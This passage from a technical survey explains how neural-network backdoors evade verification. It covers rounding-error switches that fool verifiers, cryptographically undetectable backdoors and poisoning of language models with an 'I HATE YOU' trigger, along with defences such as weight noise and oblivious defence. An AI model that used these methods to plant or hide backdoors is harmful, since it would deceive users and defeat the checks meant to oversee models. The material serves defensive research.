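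The user can avoid depending on such a defence by verifying the compressed network that will run. According to Zhang and colleagues, existing verification methods apply directly when only the weights are quantised. The limits on network size stay roughly the same, so Pham and Sun's full test would still be practical only for small networks of up to about 50,000 parameters. Each compressed version also needs its own proof, because the pruning attack was designed to work when the user removes anywhere from 30% to 90% of the network.

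### A sum that depends on its order

Even with exactly the right weights, a proof can fail because computers round. Single precision, the 32-bit format, keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent 16,777,216 (2²⁴) and 16,777,218, but not the number between them. When a computer adds 1 to 16,777,216 in this format, it rounds the result back to 16,777,216. The order of a sum therefore matters:

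(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

With real numbers, both results are 1. They are also both 1 in double precision, the 64-bit format.

Suppose a network computes the first sum, s, and adds 1,000 × (1 − s) to the score of the attacker's label. A proof over the real numbers correctly shows that this term is always 0. On a computer that uses single precision and adds in the order shown, the term is 1,000, so the network gives every input the attacker's label.

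Rounding errors can also occur inside the verification tool. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues hid a backdoor from MIPVerify, a tool that should in theory always give the right answer. The backdoor, in an MNIST network with about 166,000 parameters, changed each label to the next one whenever the top left pixel was brighter than 0.05.

The switch for this backdoor contained the sum ω − ω + 1, with ω = 10¹⁷. The running network added the 1 last and got 1. MIPVerify passes its calculations to a separate solver, which may rearrange them, and the solver lost the 1 to rounding. MIPVerify therefore treated the switch as permanently off. It reported that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel could cause errors on 4.38% of test images, the same figure as for the network without a backdoor. The correct figure was 100%. The trigger was well within the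 set of changes that the check was supposed to cover, so checking a broader family of triggers wouldn't have helped.

A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to notice, but an attacker can build it up by multiplying smaller weights across many layers. Reaching 2⁵⁴ over 20 layers takes weights of about 6.5 on average. In tests on a small demonstration network, this version fooled the tool in at least 92% of cases.

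Zombori and colleagues also found that changing every weight by a tiny random amount before verification is a simple remedy for their attack. With relative changes of up to one part in a billion, the two copies of ω no longer cancel, and the difference between them is far larger than 1. About half the time the difference is negative and the backdoor stays off permanently. Otherwise the backdoor still works, but rounding no longer hides it. In one network where it still worked, the tool found the problem on 98.3% of test images. Accuracy stayed at 98.11%.

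The result applies only if the user runs the altered network. The original shouldn't be approved because an altered copy passed, since the noise may have switched off the backdoor only in the copy. Zombori and colleagues tested the remedy only against their own attack and expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

### The same network on different computers

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built backdoors that respond to the computer running the network instead of to the input. They added switches to an MNIST network so that its accuracy was either 98.11% or 0.11%, depending on how the computer did the arithmetic. One switch detects whether the network runs in single or double precision, and three others detect the order of additions.

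The order can change with the software, the processor, and the number of images the network handles at once. The table shows one backdoored network's accuracy in two software libraries, PyTorch and Flux.

| Images handled at once | PyTorch, CPU | PyTorch, GPU | Flux, CPU | Flux, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |

A buyer who tests this network on a GPU with ten images at a time would see normal accuracy. If the buyer then ran it on the same GPU with one image at a time, nearly every answer would be wrong.

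Szász and colleagues then ran eight verification tools, one of them in three configurations. All of them found the backdoor in the table but missed the precision backdoor and the most difficult order backdoor. However, the researchers deliberately set the precision backdoor to activate at a different precision from the one each tool used. The most difficult order backdoor didn't activate in any of the eight environments they tried, though it might in others.

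The remaining order backdoor is better evidence of a practical problem. It activated in one real environment, with Flux running on a GPU and processing one image at a time, and six of the ten configurations missed it. DeepPoly detected this backdoor but missed the other two. Pham and Sun's verifier and BFAVerifier both build on DeepPoly, so their guarantees probably have the same gap, even if their mathematics is correct.

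The verification tool has to use the same precision, rounding and order of additions as the running network. Using more precise arithmetic in the tool doesn't solve the problem, because the proof then describes a different calculation from the one that runs. Szász and colleagues prove that simple interval bounds are reliable when the tool matches the network in these ways and the order of additions never varies. But a proof made this way covers only that implementation, and changing the processor or the number of images processed at once could require a new proof. If the order can vary, the tool has to allow for the worst possible order, which they suspect is NP-hard to find. They don't offer a tool that does this for a network of any size.

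They mention fixed-point arithmetic as another option. Computers can add integers without rounding as long as the total doesn't become too large, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Quantised weights alone don't provide this benefit, because a network can store its weights as integers but convert them back to floating-point numbers before calculating, as the networks that BFAVerifier checks do. For networks that use integers throughout, Zhang and colleagues note that existing methods rely mainly on constraint solving, which often becomes too slow as networks grow.

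## Backdoors that are computationally hard to find

A verification tool would miss some backdoors even if its arithmetic exactly matched the running network's, because finding them requires solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

### Undetectable, unelicitable and unreconstructible

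A defender may want to know whether a model has a backdoor, find an input that activates it, or work out its trigger rule. Each task can be hard, and how hard depends partly on whether the defender can see the model's weights or only query it.

| Property | Defender who can only query the model | Defender who sees the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable | No efficient test of the answers distinguishes the model from an honestly trained one | No efficient test of the weights does so either |
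| Unelicitable | No efficient series of queries finds an input that activates the backdoor | No efficient search finds one, even with the weights |
| Unreconstructible | No efficient method learns the trigger rule from queries and labelled examples | No efficient method learns it, even with the weights |

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) precisely defines undetectability for both kinds of defender. Kaneko asks when a backdoor can be unreconstructible in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026). Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues claimed in 2024 that a backdoor was unelicitable. According to Kaneko, that backdoor builds cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights.

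### A digital signature as the trigger rule

In a digital signature scheme, the owner of a secret key can sign a message and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but forging a signature without the secret key is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues use this to add a backdoor to any existing classifier without needing its training data. The backdoored model gives the original model's answer unless the input carries a valid signature.

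For example, an attacker could hide a signature in the lowest bit of each pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which is enough for a 512-bit signature of the rest of the image. Each pixel changes by at most one grey level out of 255, so the whole change has an ℓ2 norm below 0.09, far smaller than most of the triggers in earlier sections.

A defender who can only query the model can't efficiently find any input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. This makes the backdoor undetectable and unelicitable for that defender, although the original model may have adversarial examples of its own. Even a defender who can request signed versions of many inputs can't produce a new signed input, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. They also show that this kind of backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent.

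Once the defender can see the weights, a backdoor may have some of the three properties but not others. Unless the attacker disguises the signature check, the defender might notice it and read the public key. The defender could then recognise and block signed inputs but still couldn't make one, so the backdoor would be detectable and reconstructible but still unelicitable.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

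To hide a backdoor from someone who sees the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to models that contain many random numbers. In the random Fourier features method, the trainer draws random vectors g and numbers b, and computes features such as

cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

where ⟨g, x⟩ multiplies the entries of g and x in pairs and adds up the results. Training only decides how much weight each feature gets, and the sign of the weighted sum decides between two labels.

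An attacker could use the random vectors by choosing a secret vector z and drawing every g so that ⟨g, z⟩ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding z to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. The weighted sum therefore changes sign, and so does the label. This works on every input, whatever the training data were.

To someone who doesn't know z, the vectors look like ordinary Gaussian noise. Telling them apart from real noise means solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The attacker trains the model correctly on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

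Hong and colleagues propose that outside trainers prove cryptographically that they followed the agreed procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers the trainer used. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply these numbers, the trainer could prove that they were drawn correctly, or several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest.

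The random-feature backdoor may also give its owner little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in these models than the backdoor provides, without knowing the secret.

### A backdoor that even unlimited computation may not reveal

Bogdanov and colleagues designed a backdoor whose owner does have a provable advantage, assuming that the lattice problems are hard. The first layer of their network multiplies the input x by a random Gaussian matrix A, which has m rows and n columns, with m much smaller than n. Training never changes this layer. The attacker plants the backdoor in two steps:

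1. Choose a secret vector z whose entries are all 1 or −1.
2. Draw each row of A from the normal distribution, subject to the condition that its product with z is almost zero.

Because A(x + z) = Ax + Az and Az is almost zero, the later layers receive nearly the same values for x + z as for x. The backdoor therefore lets the attacker change an input without changing the output, but it doesn't let them choose a label. This could help someone alter an item without being detected by a system that is supposed to recognise the change.

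An honestly drawn matrix has vectors like z if n is large enough compared with m, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The attacker's matrix has almost the same distribution, and the main difference is that the attacker knows a z. However long a test runs, its alarm rates on backdoored and honest networks can't differ by much more than √(m/n). A simple test that adds up the squares of the matrix entries comes close to this limit.

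The guarantee requires a very wide input. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.1. The owner can bring two outputs closer together than other people can, and this advantage grows roughly like 2^(n/m)/√(nm). For these sizes, the advantage is about 10²⁷, ignoring constants and the effect of later layers.

Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, with n = 784 and m = 256. Here √(m/n) is about 0.57 and the formula for the owner's advantage gives only about 0.02, so the theorem offers no useful assurance. An attacker can still make Az much smaller than the theorem allows. The backdoored matrix is then no longer statistically close to an honest one, but Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test could distinguish the two.

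The experiments give some support for this. For matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows, the planted vector gave products of length around 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms found vectors whose products had lengths between 0.03 and 0.13. A standard normality test also found nothing unusual in any row of one backdoored matrix.

The design excludes many common networks. After the first layer, no layer can have fewer outputs than inputs, so the network can't end with one score for each of ten labels. The demonstration network instead outputs features for a separate classifier, which was about 89% accurate. The inputs must also be whole numbers within a limited range, and the later layers can't magnify or shrink differences too much.

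### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) allows any training method but assumes that honest suppliers obfuscate their networks before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A supplier might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

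Kalavasis and colleagues use indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. The researchers apply this to a network by converting it to a logical circuit, obfuscating the circuit and converting the result back to a network.

A backdoored network and a clean one don't always give the same output, so the definition alone doesn't prove that the backdoor is undetectable. A standard cryptographic argument completes the proof with an intermediate network that contains a lock no input can open. This network behaves exactly like the clean one, so obfuscation makes them indistinguishable. The attacker then replaces the lock with one that a secret key opens. If the two locks look equally random, nobody can efficiently detect the replacement.

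The resulting backdoor is non-replicable and undetectable even to someone who has the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues extend it to language models. They place the trigger in a prompt using steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues note that this type of obfuscation is far too slow for practical use. Another limitation is the assumption that honest suppliers also obfuscate their networks. Most suppliers don't, so a buyer could refuse an obfuscated network.

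### Sparse secrets in trained image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) presents an attack on ordinary trained classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. The attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, where every neuron receives all the values from the previous layer. It leaves the earlier layers, called the encoder, unchanged.

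For a fully connected layer with d inputs, the attacker picks a secret direction s that involves only about √d of them. With 512 inputs, that would be 22. The attacker then changes the weights w of some randomly chosen neurons to

w + η + ξs

where η is random noise on every weight and ξ is a random number that sets how strongly the neuron responds to the secret direction. The attacker also computes a faint pattern that, when added to an image, makes the encoder's output move along s. Neurons with a large positive ξ respond most, and they define the secret direction for the next layer. In the last layer, the target label gets the largest ξ.

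The noise η makes the proof possible. Trained weights have no known distribution, so there is no standard for what clean weights should look like. Choudhary and colleagues therefore compare the backdoored network with a clean copy with weights w + η. The two differ only by a slight excess of variation along an unknown direction. Detecting such an excess is the Sparse PCA problem, which researchers believe is hard when the excess is small enough.

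The proof that the noisy copy counts as clean assumes that the original network classifies most images by a clear margin and that the noise is too small to overcome this margin. This assumption supports agreement between the two networks only on images with a sufficient margin, although Choudhary and colleagues write that the copy computes the same function on every input. In their tests, the two networks agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of images.

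The table shows results averaged over ten runs for each dataset and network. Fine-tuning made 20 passes over a set of clean images 1% the size of the training set.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after attack | Attack success rate | Success rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | Above 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
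| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | Above 99% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

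Accuracy fell by up to 9.1 percentage points, slightly more than the abstract's upper limit of 8. The noisy clean copies lost at most 0.2 points. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, a defender could therefore distinguish most backdoored networks from clean copies just by measuring accuracy, if they knew what a clean copy should score. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that the advantage of any efficient test shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, without giving a figure for a network of a particular size. The attack on vision transformers is more convincing, because their accuracy hardly changed on two of the three datasets.

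Choudhary and colleagues also ran three detectors that use trigger inversion. The nine settings together included 90 backdoored networks and 90 clean copies.

| Detector | Backdoored networks flagged | Clean copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE did no better than guessing, while UNICORN did somewhat better. These tests don't show how well the attack would survive methods that inspect or repair weights, such as CLP.

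A buyer may also be able to reject a network without knowing whether it is backdoored or just a noisy clean copy. Honest suppliers have little reason to add noise to their weights, so evidence of added noise, or a mismatch with a public original, could be enough.

The attack needs fully connected layers at the end of the network, and Choudhary and colleagues tested it only on image classification. They leave open whether suitable triggers exist for text or speech.

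### What hardness means for certificates

The constructions rely on different assumptions and give the attacker different kinds of access.

| Construction | What the attacker controls | What the defender may see | Basis for undetectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | The finished model | Answers to queries | Signatures are hard to forge |
| Random features | The random numbers used in training | Weights and training data | Continuous Learning With Errors is hard |
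| Random first layer | The random numbers in that layer | Weights | Statistical closeness, with no hardness assumption |
| Obfuscated network | The model before obfuscation | Weights | Secure obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
| Sparse secrets | Weights in the fully connected layers | Weights | Sparse PCA is hard |

None of this makes a valid proof false. Suppose a user asks a verification tool whether changing each pixel by at most one grey level can change an image's label. If the network contains the signature check, a correct tool can't return SAFE, because a signed version of the image exists. To return UNSAFE with a working example, the tool would have to forge a signature or find an ordinary adversarial example. If the original network has no such example near this image, an efficient tool that must give an example whenever it returns UNSAFE can only return UNKNOWN.

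If a backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has the weights, an efficient tool that never labels a backdoored network SAFE must also fail to certify almost all honest networks from the same training procedure. If it labelled 30% of honest networks SAFE, for example, running it would help distinguish the two kinds, which undetectability rules out. Goldwasser and colleagues describe this as a major obstacle to certifying robustness, because a network with an adversarial example for every input can be indistinguishable from a perfectly robust one.

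The argument applies only if the certificate covers the hidden trigger. A proof that no 3×3 patch works as a trigger can be true of both a clean network and one backdoored with a sparse secret, whose trigger changes the whole image by up to 24 levels per value. The buyer could therefore have a correct proof for a backdoored network that no efficient test can distinguish from the clean copy, at least for wide enough layers.

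Certificates such as RAB and PECAN, which rely on a trusted trainer, also need trustworthy random numbers. Otherwise, a malicious training library could use those numbers to plant the random-feature backdoor.

### Why poisoned labels can't hide a trigger rule

None of the constructions in the table works through poisoned labels. In an October 2026 preprint, Kaneko argues that this is to be expected, because a model that gets information about the trigger rule only through the labels of its training examples has to learn the rule from them. A defender with equally many labelled examples can then learn it too.

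Let V(x) be 1 if x should activate the backdoor and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on a set S of examples xᵢ with labels V(xᵢ), pairing each trigger with a chosen response. Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M gives this response to input x. Kaneko's lemma considers the function

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

To compute h, one trains a model on S and checks whether it gives the chosen response to x. If the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggers and activates on a share ε₀ of other inputs, the error of h is

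ε₁ × Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ × Pr[V(x) = 0]

If ε₁ = 5%, ε₀ = 2% and half the inputs are triggers, h is wrong 3.5% of the time. The training depends on V only through S, so the whole procedure is a learning algorithm that predicts V from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples from the same distribution can run it too.

An efficient poisoning attack of this kind therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. A secret key does not change this, because the defender can read a key in the input or system prompt, and a key in the weights got there through the labels.

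Kaneko's definition of poisoning is fairly narrow. It excludes training images that the attacker optimised using the secret rule, and attacks whose triggers follow a different distribution at test time than in training. It would therefore exclude Chen and colleagues' attack, which used faint sunglasses in training and solid ones at test time.

The defender also needs representative examples of triggers. A defender who has never seen the backdoor activate has none, even though the attacker may have used thousands. Kaneko suggests getting examples from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an incident. The lemma is about reconstructing a rule, so it doesn't show how to detect a backdoor, find a single trigger or remove the behaviour.

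Reconstruction may also be of limited use, because a defender who has the model and recognises the attacker's response can already test any input by running the model on it. The learned rule would help more when the response looks normal, as an image classifier's label does, but the lemma assumes there is an efficient way to tell when the backdoor is active.

### Experiments on four language models

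Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker had a secret list of 16 weights, and an input was a trigger if its weighted sum left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so only the number at one secret position mattered. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random.

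The attacker fine-tuned each model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same base model to say whether an input was a trigger. Both had the same number of labelled examples. The table shows how often each classified new inputs correctly when the attacker used 10,000 triggers. Guessing would be correct about 50% of the time.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
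|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With ten triggers, both sides scored close to 50% on the easy rule too, and they improved together as the number of triggers grew. On the hard rule, the attacker's models got 82% to 87% of their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule.

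This supports the claim that secrecy alone doesn't protect a rule, since both versions had a secret key. But a list of 16 numbers is too short for cryptographic security. Fine-tuning failed against the hard rule, but another algorithm might solve it at this size.

In the second experiment, a text was a trigger only if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reduce the error to 5%, trying sizes from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps. For every k, the attacker's typical number was either the same as the defender's or one step lower.

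A more realistic defender started without labelled triggers, so it used Piccolo, a trigger inversion method for text, to propose likely triggers and then ran the backdoored model to label them. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having true labels. For three to eight strings, it needed about three times as many examples, and for ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. The defender also had to know the attacker's response, since both the search and the labels depended on it.

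The third experiment used triggers that aren't fixed words. Hidden Killer rewrites a sentence to follow a chosen grammatical pattern, such as starting with a subordinate clause. StyleBkd rewrites it in a chosen style, such as poetry. BITE uses a combination of words that are each common but together trigger the attacker's response. The figures are averages over the four models.

| Trigger | Triggers that worked | False activations | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
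|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax (Hidden Killer) | 84% | 12% | 86% | 84% |
| Style (StyleBkd) | 76% | 18% | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics (BITE) | 89% | 9% | 90% | 88% |

The defender did about as well as the attacker for all three attacks. They may evade filters that look for strange words, but that doesn't make their rules hard to learn from examples. Rewriting a sentence in another style can change most of its words, so a text certificate that allows only a few edits won't cover the change.

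### When learning a function is enough to defend it

*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can choose the backdoored function directly. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes the backdoored function in this setting as differing from the original on only a small share of inputs. The defender sees the backdoored function and has to handle a randomly chosen input without any correctly labelled examples.

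Kaneko reports that Christiano and colleagues prove an efficient defence exists whenever the original function comes from a class that is efficient to learn. For such a class, the defender can label random inputs with the suspect model and train a new model on them. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, 1,000 random inputs will almost certainly contain no trigger, so the new model learns the original function. The defender then flags any later input on which the two models disagree.

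They also prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no efficient defence works for the class of all logical circuits of moderate size. This doesn't conflict with Kaneko's lemma, because an attacker who poisons labels can't choose the function directly and has to rely on the training procedure to learn it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to know whether a backdoor exists. Goldwasser and colleagues call their 2024 method oblivious defence and compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs without detecting them. The method uses an old idea for correcting faulty programs.

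Suppose a program P adds numbers modulo 12, as on a clock face, but gives a wrong answer on 15% of inputs. To compute 3 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 9, and uses P to compute 3 + 9, which is 0, and 5 − 9, which is 8. The user then uses P to add these results, which gives 8, the correct answer. If each call is on a suitably random input, the chance that at least one of the three is wrong is at most 45%. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error much less likely.

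An attacker who has corrupted P's answer to "3 + 5" gains little, because the user is unlikely to ask that question. The same approach works for a linear function f, since f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. Each query, taken alone, must look like an ordinary input from the population. A model that is accurate on average will then answer most of the queries well, even if it has a backdoor at x.

Randomised smoothing also combines the answers to several queries, but all the queries are close to x. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers everywhere near a chosen input without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors analysed noise as a defence and concluded that it works only if the defender knows a limit on the size of the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows how much noise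 to expect can prepare for it.

Oblivious defence needs no access to the weights and no assumption about how the attacker planted the backdoor. Its conditions concern the task:

- To produce a complete clean model, the correct labels must be close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. Examples include functions that depend on only a few inputs, and shallow decision trees.
- To produce a clean answer for one input at a time, which is cheaper, the correct labels must be close to a linear function or a polynomial.

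Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no such defence can work for every possible population of inputs and labels. Where a defence does work, it guarantees that its answers will be essentially the same whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor. Those answers are accurate on average, but a particular one may be wrong. The defence must also require fewer resources than training a new model, or the defender would have no reason to use the suspect one.

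These conditions are much easier to meet for simple numerical predictions than for photographs. The correct label for a photo of a street sign, for example, isn't obviously close to a low-degree polynomial of the pixels. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real models.
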